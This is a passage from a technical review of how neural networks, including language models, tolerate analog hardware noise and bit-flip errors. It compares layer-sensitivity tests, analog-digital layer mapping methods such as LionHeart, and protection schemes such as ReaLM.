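At these levels, VANT matched the accuracy of ordinary noisy training at σ_train or exceeded it by up to one point. The method also worked on ResNet-50 and on harder image datasets without new tuning. The abstract gives a rise from 38.5% to 89.9% on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet.

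The gains are small below σ_train = 0.5, partly because the measure tests every network up to σ = 3.0. For a network meant for a chip with a noise level of 0.1, this includes noise up to thirty times as strong, which may never occur in practice. Wang and colleagues suspect that they chose θ badly for σ_train = 0.3. They used 0.05, while their rule of thumb would give 0.12.

VANT varies the noise over time and between chips, but at any moment every layer gets the same level, so it does not use a layer profile.

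### Training compared with repetition

Noisy training had a much larger effect than guided repetition. To raise μ as much by repetition alone, LeNet-5 would need about 82 runs of every layer, ResNet-18 about 37 and VGG-11 about 370, because the number of runs grows with the square of the improvement. Guided repetition would need fewer runs, but the six tests suggest that it makes μ only 11 to 52% higher than uniform repetition does with the same number of runs.

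The comparison is somewhat unfair to repetition. The noise in these training experiments had a fixed size, so part of the gain from training may come from larger activations, which a chip with a limited signal range may not allow. Repetition doesn't need larger activations, and it also works on networks that can't be retrained.

Combining the two methods also makes sense. Noisy training requires extra computation only once, and repetition could then reduce the noise that remains. The profile would need measuring again after training, because training with noise changes which layers are fragile. If it made the layers more alike, guided repetition would help less. The six tests don't show whether this happens, because they all used networks trained without noise. In their study of hardening methods, Wang and colleagues suggested future work on methods adapted to each layer's sensitivity.

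### Learning a noise level for each layer

Some researchers have used unequal noise during training or fine-tuning, though not always for the same purpose. *Enhance DNN Adversarial Robustness and Efficiency via Injecting Noise to Non-Essential Neurons* (Liu, Gagnon and colleagues, 2024) selects individual neurons instead of layers. The network first makes a rough estimate of each neuron's output, which takes little computation. It then computes the neurons with the largest estimates exactly and uses the rough estimates for the rest, which acts as noise. With 90% of its neurons approximated, ResNet-18 was about 15 percentage points more accurate under two standard adversarial attacks than an adversarially trained network. This shows that many neurons can be imprecise without ruining a network, but the method was meant to resist attackers, and the tests do not measure tolerance to noise from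 a chip.

*Combining Gradients and Probabilities for Heterogeneous Approximation of Neural Networks* (Trommer, Waschneck and Kumar, 2022) comes closer to combining a layer profile with noisy training. The work concerns approximate multipliers, digital circuits that save energy by giving slightly wrong products. A designer has to choose one of dozens of multiplier types for each layer, which leaves far too many combinations to try.

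They replaced this choice with a noise level σ_l for each layer l, which the network learns together with its weights:

ỹ = y + σ_l · s_l · ε

Here y is an output of the layer, ỹ is its noisy version, and s_l is the standard deviation of the layer's outputs in the current batch of images. Because the noise grows with the outputs, the network can't escape it by enlarging its weights. Training minimises

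L = L_task − λ · Σ c_l · min(|σ_l|, σ_max)

L_task is the usual training error, c_l is the layer's share of all multiplications, and λ sets the weight of energy savings in the training loss. Without the second term, training could drive every σ_l to zero. The cap σ_max prevents training from lowering L indefinitely by adding more noise.

After training, each layer gets the lowest-energy multiplier whose predicted error is at most σ_l. The network then trains for a few more passes through the data using simulations of the chosen multipliers. Trommer and colleagues compared their results on CIFAR-10 with those of two earlier methods. The table gives the energy saved on multiplications, followed by the accuracy lost in percentage points.

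| Method | Chosen per layer | Retrained | ResNet-8 | ResNet-14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALWANN, a search method from 2019 | Yes | No | 30%, 1.7 | 30%, 0.9 |
| One multiplier type throughout | No | Yes | 58%, 0.9 | 57%, 0.9 |
| Trommer and colleagues | Yes | Yes | 70%, 0.5 | 75%, 0.9 |

Retraining with a single type of multiplier saved nearly twice as much energy as choosing multipliers layer by layer without retraining, and doing both saved the most. This fits the comparison between noisy training and guided repetition, where training gives most of the benefit but differences between layers are still worth using afterwards.

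The table mixes methods from different research groups, so the differences may have other causes. Trommer and colleagues made a closer comparison with VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, counting a prediction as correct if the right class was among the top five. The original network scored 80.6%. At an energy saving of about 53%, networks with a single multiplier type scored 79.6% and 79.7% after retraining, and the network with a multiplier chosen for each layer scored 80.1%. Choosing by layer roughly halved the loss in accuracy, although the difference is only about half a point.

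Even this gain may not come entirely from the choice of multipliers. In a separate test on ResNet-20, networks trained first with the learned noise ended up more accurate than networks that went straight to retraining with the same multipliers. If the uniform VGG-16 networks skipped the noisy stage, that explains some of their disadvantage. A fairer test would train them with noise first too, using one noise level for all layers.

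The learned levels also reflect more than fragility. The first and last layers received the most accurate multipliers in VGG-16, AlexNet and MobileNetV2, which matches what Garg and colleagues found for ResNet-50. But the training objective rewards noise in proportion to c_l, so it does little to make a layer with few multiplications noisy, even if that layer could tolerate a lot. Trommer and colleagues intended this, because keeping a small layer precise takes few extra resources. Measuring such a layer's fragility would still require adding noise to it alone.

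## Choosing which layers run on analog and which on digital hardware

A designer can avoid analog noise in a fragile layer by running that layer on digital circuits. Analog circuits are faster and use less energy, so the aim is to keep as little of the network digital as accuracy allows. Garg and colleagues found that an analog chip's effective precision varies a lot from layer to layer, but is no higher in the layers that need more precision.

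Each layer can run on either kind of hardware, so a network with L layers has 2^L possible assignments. AlexNet, with seven layers, has 128. The small version of the language model GPT-2 has 49 weight matrices, and so about 560 trillion possible assignments. Testing one assignment properly can mean retraining the network, so designers need a faster method that evaluates the layers one at a time.

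### A DNA-reading chip and its 80-weight first layer

*CiMBA* (Simon, Boybat and colleagues, 2025) presents a chip designed for portable DNA sequencers, which pull a strand of DNA through a tiny pore and record how it changes an electric current. A neural network then translates the recording into the letters of the DNA sequence. The starting network, Dorado Fast, has about 470,000 weights across three convolutional layers, five LSTM layers (which carry information from one moment of the recording to the next) and a fully connected output layer.

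The design stores the weights in phase-change memory, whose conductances drift after programming. The chip did not exist yet, but Simon and colleagues wrote the weights into an array of real memory cells and tracked their drift for a day. Accuracy fell by more than 7%, even though they had retrained the network with simulated analog noise. A simulation gave the same result.

To find the source of the accuracy loss, they kept one part of the network digital, ran the rest with analog noise, and measured the accuracy. The convolutional layers were highly sensitive to noise, especially the first. Running only that layer digitally reduced the loss to 4.17%. The layer has 80 weights, less than 0.02% of the network, and running it digitally doesn't slow the chip down because the LSTM layers are the bottleneck.

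Simon and colleagues explain the sensitivity by the layer's small filters. Each output is a sum over only five memory cells, so there is little averaging of their errors. To see when this explanation works, suppose an output combines n inputs x with n weights w of typical size w₀, and each stored weight has an independent error of standard deviation σ_w. The error in the output has variance σ_w²‖x‖². The energy of the signal is n·w₀²·‖x‖²·cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the weights and the input. Therefore

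noise / signal = (σ_w / w₀)² / (n · cos²θ)

If the input matches the pattern in the weights, cos²θ is close to 1 and more inputs reduce the relative error. Five inputs reduce it by a factor of 2.2, while the 192 inputs of an LSTM layer can reduce it by a factor of nearly 14. If the input is unrelated to the weights, cos²θ is about 1/n and the number of inputs doesn't affect the relative error. The explanation is plausible because trained filters respond to patterns that occur in the data. But every later layer also depends on the first layer's output, and the test can't separate the two causes.

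The layer test also influenced the design of a new network, AL-Dorado, which has wider LSTM layers and lost only 1.96%. It has 3.6 times as many weights as Dorado Fast and differs in several other ways, so it is unclear how much of this improvement comes from knowing which layers were fragile.

### Cleaning one layer instead of disturbing it

This test reverses single-layer injection by removing the noise from one layer of a noisy network. *Cross-Layer Optimization for Fault-Tolerant Deep Learning* (2023) applies it to hardware faults, scoring each layer of VGG-16 and each block of ResNet-50 by the accuracy gained from protecting it alone. The highest and lowest scores differed by more than ten percentage points. Protecting the layers in order of score raised accuracy quickly at first and then more slowly.

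If the noise from different layers adds up, both tests give the same ranking of layers. Let v_i be the variance that layer i contributes to the output, V the total from all layers, and D(v) the accuracy lost when the output has variance v. Single-layer injection measures D(v_i), and the reversed test measures D(V) − D(V − v_i). Both quantities increase with v_i, though their sizes can be very different.

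The rankings can differ when layers interact. In this invented example, layers P and Q carry the same information along two routes, so the network tolerates noise in either one but loses 20 points when both are noisy. Layer R has no substitute, and the network always loses 4 points when R is noisy.

| Layer | Points lost with noise only in this layer | Points regained by cleaning only this layer |
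|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 19 |
| Q | 1 | 19 |
| R | 4 | 4 |

A designer who relied on single-layer injection would move R to digital hardware first and regain 4 points instead of 19. The reversed test makes the better first choice, P, but the rest of its ranking no longer holds once P is digital. Removing the noise from Q then gains only 1 more point, so R should come next.

The reversed test also fails when the noise is too strong. If two layers are each noisy enough to ruin the network, cleaning only one of them changes nothing, so every layer scores zero. Adding noise to one layer at a time would identify both. Damage can build up quickly enough for this to matter. *Benchmarking Inference Performance of Deep Learning Models on Analog Devices* (2020) added noise to the first layer of ResNet-50, then to the first two, and so on, and accuracy fell towards zero.

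Another option is to disturb several layers at once and estimate each one's share of the effect on accuracy. *Energy-Efficient Stochastic Computing (SC) Neural Networks for Internet of Things Devices* (2025) does this for hardware that represents numbers as random streams of bits, where shorter streams save energy but are less precise. The paper argues that single-layer tests miss the combined effect. It estimates that the first two layers accounted for more than 80% of that effect.

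### LionHeart: switching layers one by one

Lammie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIONHEART*, describe a method from IBM and the Swiss university EPFL that tests the network again after every choice. It starts with a network trained digitally and works as follows:

1. Rank the layers by the number of multiplications they need, largest first.
2. Switch the next layer in the ranking to simulated analog hardware.
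3. Retrain the whole network, with noise in the analog layers, until the training error stops falling.
4. Measure the average accuracy, including the drift expected a day after programming.
5. If the accuracy is within a chosen threshold of the original, leave the layer analog. Otherwise return it to digital.
6. Continue until every layer has had its turn.

AlexNet needs seven rounds of retraining instead of 128. Each layer is also tested with the noise from the layers already switched, so the test includes some of the interactions missed by adding noise to a single layer of a clean network.

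The weakness is that all the layers share one threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5% and the first layer uses up 4%. That leaves 1% for all the others, even if keeping the first layer digital would have allowed several of them to run on analog hardware. Lammie and colleagues acknowledge that this can lead to a poor mapping.

Researchers applied the method to five image classifiers and to MobileBERT, a language model with 169 layers that can run on either kind of hardware. With a threshold of 5%, ResNet-8 could do almost 60% of its multiplications on analog hardware. Running the whole network on analog hardware lowered its accuracy by 20%. The researchers then simulated three of the larger networks on an ARM processor with analog arrays attached, and compared the running times with those on the processor's own digital vector unit.

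| Network | Speedup, all layers analog | Speedup, LionHeart with 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 550% | 425% |
| VGG-16 | 660% | 285% |
| MobileNetV2 | 24% | nearly 24% |

AlexNet kept about three quarters of the possible speedup and VGG-16 less than half. MobileNetV2 gains little from any mapping because it spends much of its time fetching data, and faster multiplication doesn't reduce that time. Energy savings followed the speedups closely.

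For ResNet-8, which has ten layers to place, Lammie and colleagues also trained all 1,024 possible mappings. LionHeart was highly effective compared with the best of these as long as less than 80% of the multiplications were analog. At around 60% it beat all of them, so the exhaustive search is not a true upper limit. LionHeart could beat it because the training differed. The exhaustive search switched all the analog layers at once, whereas LionHeart switches them one at a time and retrains after each. Some of LionHeart's accuracy therefore probably comes from gradual noisy training rather than a good choice of layers. ResNet-8 is also the smallest of the networks, so the comparison is weak evidence of how close LionHeart gets to the best mapping of a large one.

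Retraining after each step also takes time. *Our Nature Communications Paper* (2026), a post about a competing method from a group at IBM led by Hadjer Benmeziane, puts the search time of methods like LionHeart at more than 16 hours for larger networks. The competing method trains one large network that contains an analog and several digital versions of every layer, then selects the best combination. The post reports 94.2% accuracy for ResNet-20, against 84.25% with LionHeart. But the competing method also widened the network from 0.26 to 0.86 million weights, so this is not a fair comparison of the mappings.

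### Do large layers tolerate noise?

LionHeart starts with the largest layers because they bring the most speedup and because Lammie and colleagues expect them to have more redundancy and so tolerate noise better. The tiny first layer of Dorado Fast fits this expectation.

The number of multiplications is a poor measure of redundancy. In the CIFAR-10 version of VGG-16, the second convolutional layer applies 36,864 weights at 1,024 positions in the image, which takes about 38 million multiplications. One of the last convolutional layers applies 2.36 million weights at only four positions, which takes about 9 million. LionHeart would try the earlier layer first, even though it has a sixty-fourth as many weights as the later one.

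LionHeart's results also count against the idea. Convolutional layers ended up on analog hardware more often than fully connected ones, but among layers of the same type, the choice depended on the trained weights, not the network's structure. The structure determines how many multiplications a layer needs, so that number can't have been the deciding factor.

GPT-2 is a clearer counterexample. Lammie (2026), in *Heterogeneous Mapping for Analog In-Memory Computing Accelerators*, switched each of its 49 weight matrices to simulated analog hardware in turn, while keeping the other 48 exact. This is single-layer injection, with rounding and programming noise calibrated to phase-change memory. The table shows the average rise in perplexity over ten random draws of the noise. GPT-2 has 12 similar blocks, numbered from 0, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part.

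| Weight matrix | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Attention output, block 0 | 33.1 |
| Feed-forward input, block 1 | 14.0 |
| Feed-forward output, block 0 | 12.8 |
| Feed-forward input, block 2 | 11.8 |
| Attention output, block 11 | 7.3 |
| Final output layer | 6.4 |
| Attention output, blocks 2 to 10 | below 0.22 each |

The attention output matrices are all the same size, but the one in block 0 is at least 150 times as sensitive to noise as those in the middle blocks. Lammie attributes this to noise in block 0 spreading through all the later blocks, before the model has built up any redundancy to absorb it. The final output layer, which is the largest matrix, is also among the more sensitive.

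Lammie suggests keeping the nine matrices that raise perplexity by more than 3 when noise is added digital and running the other 40, or 82%, on analog hardware, and calls this rule conservative. But roughly 40% of the multiplications would stay digital, because the final output layer alone holds about 31% of the weights. Adding noise to any one of the twelve matrices that compute the blocks' queries, keys and values raises perplexity by about 1 to 3, so adding it to all twelve might raise perplexity by 12 to 36. Lammie notes that the combined damage could be greater than the sum and leaves this problem to the later stages of the design.

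### Should the first and last layers be digital?

An older rule is to run the first and last layers on digital hardware and everything else on analog. The rule has some theoretical support: *Fundamental aspects of noise in analog-hardware neural networks* found that networks of linear neurons are sensitive to noise mainly in their first and final layers. It also needs little digital hardware in image classifiers, because those two layers are small. *An Algorithm-Hardware Co-design Framework to Overcome Imperfections of Mixed-signal DNN Accelerators* (2022) reports 1,728 and 5,120 weights for the first and last layers of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, compared with 2,359,296 for the seventeenth. The paper's method selects individual weights or channels to protect, and it selected a large part of those two layers.

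The rule has had mixed results in practice. When Lammie and colleagues applied it to their five image classifiers, nearly all the multiplications were analog, but accuracy varied unpredictably and, in four of the five networks, was lower than with any other method they compared. In their own mappings, the first layer was usually among the most sensitive, but the middle layers were generally more sensitive than the last. The search described in *Our Nature Communications Paper*, however, consistently made the first and last layers of convolutional networks digital.

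In MobileBERT, a layer's type seems to matter more than its position. Attention layers stayed analog in 61 to 81% of LionHeart's mappings, depending on the block, compared with 40 to 52% for the blocks' output layers.

In GPT-2, the rule would correctly protect the final output layer, though this would keep almost a third of the weights digital. But it would miss the most sensitive matrix, which is not the first one in block 0. Even protecting all of block 0 would leave out the two sensitive matrices in blocks 1 and 2. The rule is a reasonable starting point for convolutional networks, but it can't replace measuring each layer's sensitivity.

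### Placing experts and tokens instead of layers

Because matrices inside a block differ, a whole layer may be too coarse a unit to assign to analog or digital hardware. Mixture-of-experts models can be divided more finely because they replace the feed-forward part of each block with many smaller networks, called experts. A router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to only a few of them.

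*Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* keeps the parts of the model that process every token, such as attention and the final output layer, on digital hardware. It scores each expert by taking the largest neuron weight norm in each of the expert's weight matrices and multiplying these norms together. The highest-scoring experts in each block also run on digital hardware, and the rest run on analog hardware without retraining.

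The paper uses this score because programming noise grows with the largest weights in a column of memory cells. It proves, for a simplified model with one block, that experts specialising in common tokens develop neurons with larger weights. If the rarer of two relevant tokens appears with frequency α, computing the common-token experts digitally lets the others tolerate about (1 − α)/α times as much noise, or nine times as much when α = 0.1.

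The table shows simulated results for OLMoE, a model with 7 billion parameters. Accuracy is the average over eight benchmarks, and a noise level of 1.0 corresponds to measurements from a real phase-change chip.

| Digital parts | Share of parameters | Accuracy, noise 1.0 | Accuracy, noise 2.5 | Tokens per second | Tokens per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 61.1% | 49.7% | 768 | 23,949 |
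| Parts that process every token | 5.4% | 62.0% | 56.7% | 49,781 | 124 |
| The same plus 1/8 of the experts | 17.0% | 62.4% | 58.6% | 24,924 | 62 |
| The same plus 1/4 of the experts | 28.7% | 62.5% | 59.6% | 14,514 | 36 |
| Everything | 100% | 63.2% | 63.2% | 4,220 | 11 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first 5.4% of parameters moved to digital hardware. At the higher noise level, moving them regains 7 points, while also moving the highest-scoring eighth of the experts adds less than 2. Attention holds only 3.88% of the parameters, but running it alone on analog hardware did more harm than running only the lower-scoring seven eighths of the experts that way, even though those experts hold 81.5%. Protecting the parts that process every token is therefore more important than protecting any particular expert. The score was still a better way to choose experts than three alternatives, including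 how often the router used each expert.

Moving just 5.4% of the parameters from analog to digital hardware cuts the number of tokens per joule by a factor of almost 200, although the mixed system is still about twelve times as efficient as a fully digital one. The mixed system is also far faster than either a fully digital system or a fully analog one, which can't speed up by processing many requests together.

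*Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between analog and digital hardware by token position. A language model stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a memory called the KV cache. Feng and colleagues found that noise does the most harm in the entries for the first tokens, which receive a lot of attention throughout the text, and for the most recent tokens. They kept the first 8 entries and up to 120 of the most recent ones on digital hardware. Across nine models, average perplexity was 11.06 without noise, 33.91 with the whole cache on analog hardware and 11.95 with those entries kept digital. The noise model came from measurements of real chips, but the language models ran in simulation.

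### When sensitivity changes from one token to the next

All these placements stay fixed, or follow a fixed rule about position. Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Hybrid Computing for Robust and Efficient LLaMA 3.2-1B Inference*, instead chose between a noisy and an exact version of each matrix multiplication while the model was running. For operation i, their router calculates

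S_i = αA_i + βσ + γE + δL

A_i is the size of the operation's input activations, σ the noise level, E the model's uncertainty about the next token, and L the length of the text so far. The weights α, β, γ and δ are constants tuned beforehand. If S_i is below a threshold, the operation runs on the noisy path.

| Method | Operations on the noisy path | Perplexity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exact | 0% | 18.4 | 3.00 |
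| All noisy | 100% | 24.6 | 1.00 |
| Fixed choice of operations | 60% | 21.7 | 1.80 |
| Choice at each step | 67% | 19.9 | 1.65 |

Choosing at each step gave lower perplexity than the fixed choice and used fewer resources. Adeseye and colleagues conclude that sensitivity depends on the model's state as well as on the layer. This is quite likely, since a small error can more easily change the prediction when two candidates for the next token are almost equally probable.

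Their experiment is only indirect evidence, however. They don't report choosing the fixed 60% by sensitivity, so a fixed assignment based on a layer profile might have done much better. They also removed each of the router's four terms in turn, and perplexity rose every time. But removing a term lowers the score, which sends more operations to the noisy path, so some increase was to be expected.

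At each step, the noise level, uncertainty and text length in the formula are the same for every operation, and only A_i differs. Removing A_i did the least harm, raising perplexity from 19.9 to 20.2. The router's choice between analog and exact digital arithmetic therefore depends mostly on the step and hardly on the operation. Replacing A_i with each operation's sensitivity, as measured in a layer profile, could supply the missing information, but Adeseye and colleagues did not try this.

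The noise was simulated, with independent Gaussian errors and no drift. The proxy for resource use assumes an exact operation uses three times as much as a noisy one, and it leaves out the router and data movement. A real chip would probably need to store the weights in both analog and digital form, because any operation might have to run on either path.

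## Bit-flip errors in language models, by layer and by component

Analog noise disturbs almost every number in a calculation by a small amount. Bit flips in digital chips, which turn a 0 in a number into a 1 or the reverse, are much rarer but sometimes change the number far more.

### How large the error can be

In a whole number, flipping a bit adds or subtracts a fixed power of two. Language models often use floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation: some bits hold the digits and others hold an exponent. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the effect of flipping bit j of the exponent from 0 to 1. It multiplies the number by

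2^(2^j)

and flipping the bit from 1 to 0 divides by the same factor. The lowest exponent bit (j = 0) only doubles or halves the number. The table shows what happens when the highest bit below the sign bit flips.

| Number format | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer | 50 | 114 |
| 32-bit integer | 1,000 | 1,073,742,824 |
| FP16 (16-bit floating point) | 0.5 | 32,768 |
| BF16 (16 bits, more of them for the exponent) | 0.5 | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

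The BF16 example comes from *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* (Sun, Coalson and colleagues, 2025). In FP16, the same flip turns any number between 1 and 2 into "not a number", an error code that makes every sum containing it "not a number" too.

Many flips are timing errors, which happen when a circuit doesn't finish a calculation before the next tick of the chip's clock. *The Quest for Reliable AI Accelerators* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lists ageing transistors, manufacturing differences, temperature and low voltage as possible causes. Designers can prevent timing errors by running the chip at a higher voltage than it usually needs, but this wastes energy. Radiation also flips bits, especially in satellites.

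*Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives typical error rates per bit of 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ for data-centre memory with error correction, 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁸ for on-chip memory at normal voltage, and up to 10⁻⁵ under radiation. At a rate of 10⁻¹⁰, a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights would contain about 11 flipped bits.

### What happens inside a transformer block

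A language model keeps a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for every token in the text. Each block updates it in five steps:

1. Normalization rescales the hidden state to a standard spread.
2. Three weight matrices, the query, key and value projections, turn the result into three new lists. The model compares each token's query with the keys of the tokens before it and its own, and the softmax function converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. The model then uses these shares to average the values.
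3. The output projection turns this average into an update, which the block adds to the hidden state.
4. A second normalization rescales the new hidden state.
5. The up projection expands it to a longer list, an activation function changes each number, and the down projection shrinks the list to its original length. The block adds this to the hidden state too.

Some models, such as LLaMA, have an extra "gate" projection beside the up projection. Only the output and down projections write directly to the hidden state. After the last block, another normalization and a final output layer give every token in the vocabulary a score.

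### Similar blocks, very different components

In *ReaLM*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) simulated timing errors in OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B. The models multiplied 8-bit integers and stored the results as 32-bit integers. The researchers flipped bits at random positions in the matrix of results. When comparing blocks or components, they always flipped the 30th bit.

They first injected errors into all the components of one block at a time. The blocks responded similarly, although earlier ones were somewhat more vulnerable. When they instead injected errors into one type of component at a time, across all blocks, the output and down projections in both models were far more sensitive than the other components. Testing block by block could not show this difference, because every block contains the same components.

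The researchers also kept the total error constant and varied how they divided it, from a few large errors to many small ones. The key projection tolerated both extremes and did worst with a moderate number of medium-sized errors. The output projection tolerated the error only when it was split into many small ones.

This may explain an apparent conflict with Lammie's test of analog noise in GPT-2, where the output projections of the middle blocks tolerated noise better than the query, key and value projections. Analog noise consists of many small errors, the only kind the output projection tolerated in OPT-1.3B. A layer profile measured with Gaussian noise may therefore be a poor predictor of which layers are sensitive to bit flips.

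### How normalization spreads a large error

Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to the normalization step that follows the two fragile components. OPT uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the hidden state from each value and divides by the standard deviation. LLaMA uses RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square.

Take a hidden state with only four values, and suppose a bit flip adds 1,000 to the first of them.

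| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Clean, after either normalization | 0.63 | −0.63 | 1.26 | −1.26 |
| With the error | 1,001 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| With the error, after LayerNorm | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.57 | −0.58 |
| With the error, after RMSNorm | 2.00 | −0.002 | 0.004 | −0.004 |

The error raises the mean from 0 to 250 and the standard deviation from 1.6 to 434. LayerNorm then makes the three undamaged values almost identical, while RMSNorm shrinks them almost to zero. In both cases, the next layer receives little of the information those values carried.

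Normalization limits the size of the wrong value. After n values are normalized, none can exceed about √n, which is 64 for the 4,096 values in LLaMA-2-7B's hidden state. Once an error is large enough, making it larger therefore does little extra harm. But the original error stays in the hidden state, because later blocks only add to that state, and it distorts every later normalization of the affected token unless another update happens to cancel it.

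Batch normalization in image classifiers doesn't have this problem when the network is in use, because one wrong activation can't change its stored statistics.

Many small errors do less harm because they barely change the mean and spread. An error in a key can only change the attention weights between tokens, since softmax keeps each weight between 0 and 1.

Normalization is probably only part of the explanation. In these tests, the model rounded the key projection's results back to 8 bits, which capped any large error, while the output projection's results remained floating-point numbers. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of a component's position from the effect of its number format.

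In *FT2*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025) protected all but one type of projection in a model, injected faults everywhere, and counted wrong answers. In GPT-J-6B, 0.29 to 0.38% of answers were wrong when the query, key or up projection was left unprotected, compared with 0.75 to 1.82% for the value, output or down projection. The output and down projections were therefore fragile here too, but so was the value projection, which had seemed robust in OPT-1.3B. No normalization directly follows the value projection. If OPT-1.3B also rounded its values to 8 bits, as seems likely, the resulting cap on their size would explain why they looked safe there.

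Sun and colleagues propose instead that a component is critical if no scaling step or activation function comes before the next projection. This rule correctly identifies the value projection as critical, but it works for the output and down projections only if normalization doesn't count as scaling, even though normalization rescales its input.

### Correcting only the errors that matter

The differences between components shaped ReaLM's protection scheme, which builds on a checksum method from the 1980s. For a matrix product Y = WX, the chip adds up the rows of W and multiplies the resulting row by X. Without errors, the result equals the column sums of Y. The classical method repeats the whole multiplication whenever the two differ, even if the error is harmless.

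ReaLM instead works as follows:

1. Calculate the mismatch in every column and add these up to get a total, D.
2. Ignore mismatches below a size threshold. On a logarithmic scale, this threshold is b − (a − 1) · log₂ D, so it falls as the total error grows.
3. Count the remaining mismatches, and repeat the multiplication at normal voltage if there are more than the component's limit.

Xie and colleagues used injection tests to choose a, b and the limit. Robust components are allowed a certain number of errors of any size, but the output and down projections are not, so a single large error in them can trigger a repeat.

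Tolerating some errors lets the chip run at a lower voltage. The table shows the best voltage for each component and the energy saved compared with earlier protection methods. The normal voltage is 0.9 V.

| Component | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Value projection | 0.65 V, 35.83% | 0.70 V, 24.67% |
| Query projection | 0.70 V, 28.68% | 0.71 V, 24.26% |
| Key projection | 0.72 V, 23.11% | 0.72 V, 24.17% |
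| Up projection | 0.75 V, 15.01% | 0.77 V, 16.56% |
| Output projection | 0.82 V, 3.38% | 0.83 V, 2.40% |
| Down projection | 0.83 V, 3.14% | 0.83 V, 3.12% |

ReaLM's main figures each come from a single component. Errors in OPT-1.3B's key projection at 0.72 V raised perplexity by 18.54 without protection and by 0.29 with it. The 0.29 figure is partly a design choice, since Xie and colleagues set the scheme to allow a rise of 0.3. The saving of up to 35.83% applies to the value projection. The added circuits increase the chip's area by 1.42% and its power use by 1.79%.

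The savings for a whole model would depend on whether the chip can change its voltage between components. If every component had to run at the same voltage, that voltage would have to stay above 0.8 V for the output and down projections, and most of the savings would disappear.

### Faults in GPU instructions

ReaLM flips bits only in the results of matrix multiplications. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead injected faults into the individual instructions of a working GPU. They tested two sizes each of GPT2, Llama3.2 and Qwen3. Their tool randomly picked one of the instructions the GPU executed and flipped one bit in a number that instruction was about to use.

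This method also catches faults in memory addresses, which often crash the program. Averaged over the six models, a single fault caused a crash or changed the output in 21.7% of runs, and eight faults did so in 85.6%. Of the silent errors, in which the program finished but gave a different output, 89% came from wrong numbers and the rest from wrong addresses. In one case, a bit flip turned a value of about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷.

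The component test used 5,000 faults per model. For each component, Chai and colleagues divided the number of wrong model outputs by the number of faults that visibly changed the component's own output. The final output layer had the highest ratio in every model, reaching more than 0.18 in Qwen3-0.6B. The ratio was about 0.03 to 0.06 for attention and feed-forward layers and generally below 0.02 for normalization.

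The GPU study's normalization result is compatible with ReaLM's because the faults enter at different points. In ReaLM, the error is already in the hidden state when normalization begins, so it distorts the mean and spread. In the GPU study, a fault counts as a normalization fault only if it occurs during normalization. A fault in the output projection counts as an attention fault, even if it later distorts a normalization. Many normalization faults probably change just one rescaled value, which goes into the next projections while the uncorrupted hidden state bypasses them.

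The way Chai and colleagues calculated the rates may widen the gap. They count a fault as a visible change even when it changes many normalized values by only a tiny amount, which will rarely change a word. They also treat attention as a single component, which averages the robust key projection with the fragile output projection.

The final output layer is a plausible weak point because no later layer can reduce its errors, but ReaLM did not test it. Wen and colleagues flipped bits in stored weights and found that models began producing meaningless text at lower error rates when the flips were in the attention or feed-forward layers than when they were in the final output layer. This ranking reflects size as well as fragility, because a larger component receives more flips at the same error rate per bit, and the feed-forward layers typically held over 60% of the weights in their models.

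Sampling by instruction has a similar effect on the total risk, but not on the rates themselves. A component's contribution to wrong outputs is

q · d · v

where q is its share of the executed instructions, d is the chance that a fault changes its output, and v is the rate that Chai and colleagues report. Suppose the final output layer has v = 0.18 and runs 10% of the instructions, while the feed-forward layers have v = 0.05 and run 60%. If d is the same for both, the feed-forward layers cause 1.7 times as many wrong outputs, despite their lower rate.

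The layer test used another 5,000 faults per model and treated each block as one layer. In Llama3.2-3B, the rate for layer 0 was close to 0.3, then fell quickly and levelled off. Llama3.2-1B had no layer above 0.1. Most layers in the Qwen3 models were below 0.05, with isolated peaks such as layer 18 in the smaller model.

Blocks of the same model run almost the same instructions, so they should receive similar numbers of faults. With 28 blocks, each would receive at most about 180, or fewer excluding crashes and faults with no visible effect. If a block has 100 usable faults, a rate of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.05, so the peak at layer 0 is very unlikely to be due to chance. But a rate of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.02, so some of the smaller peaks could easily be due to chance.

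### Where errors fade and where they persist

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, found the opposite pattern by depth. They flipped one bit at a time in Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-7B and Gemma-7B, and accuracy was lowest when the flipped bit was in the last three or four blocks. On a set of science questions, Phi scored 85.20% with no bits flipped. It scored 81.26 to 82.21% with a flipped bit in one of its first 29 blocks, and 80.16 to 80.39% with one in its last three.

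They conclude that earlier blocks correct errors through their activation functions and residual connections. This correction seems modest, since an error in an early block still lowered performance by 3 to 4 points, compared with about 5 for an error in a late block.

The timing of the errors may explain why early blocks looked worse in ReaLM. Huang and colleagues injected errors while the model was computing its first output token, after it had processed the rest of the prompt, so the errors could not spread to earlier tokens. When an error occurs while the model is reading the prompt, an early block can pass it on to many other tokens through attention. Xie and colleagues found that errors during prompt reading did more harm than errors during later generation.

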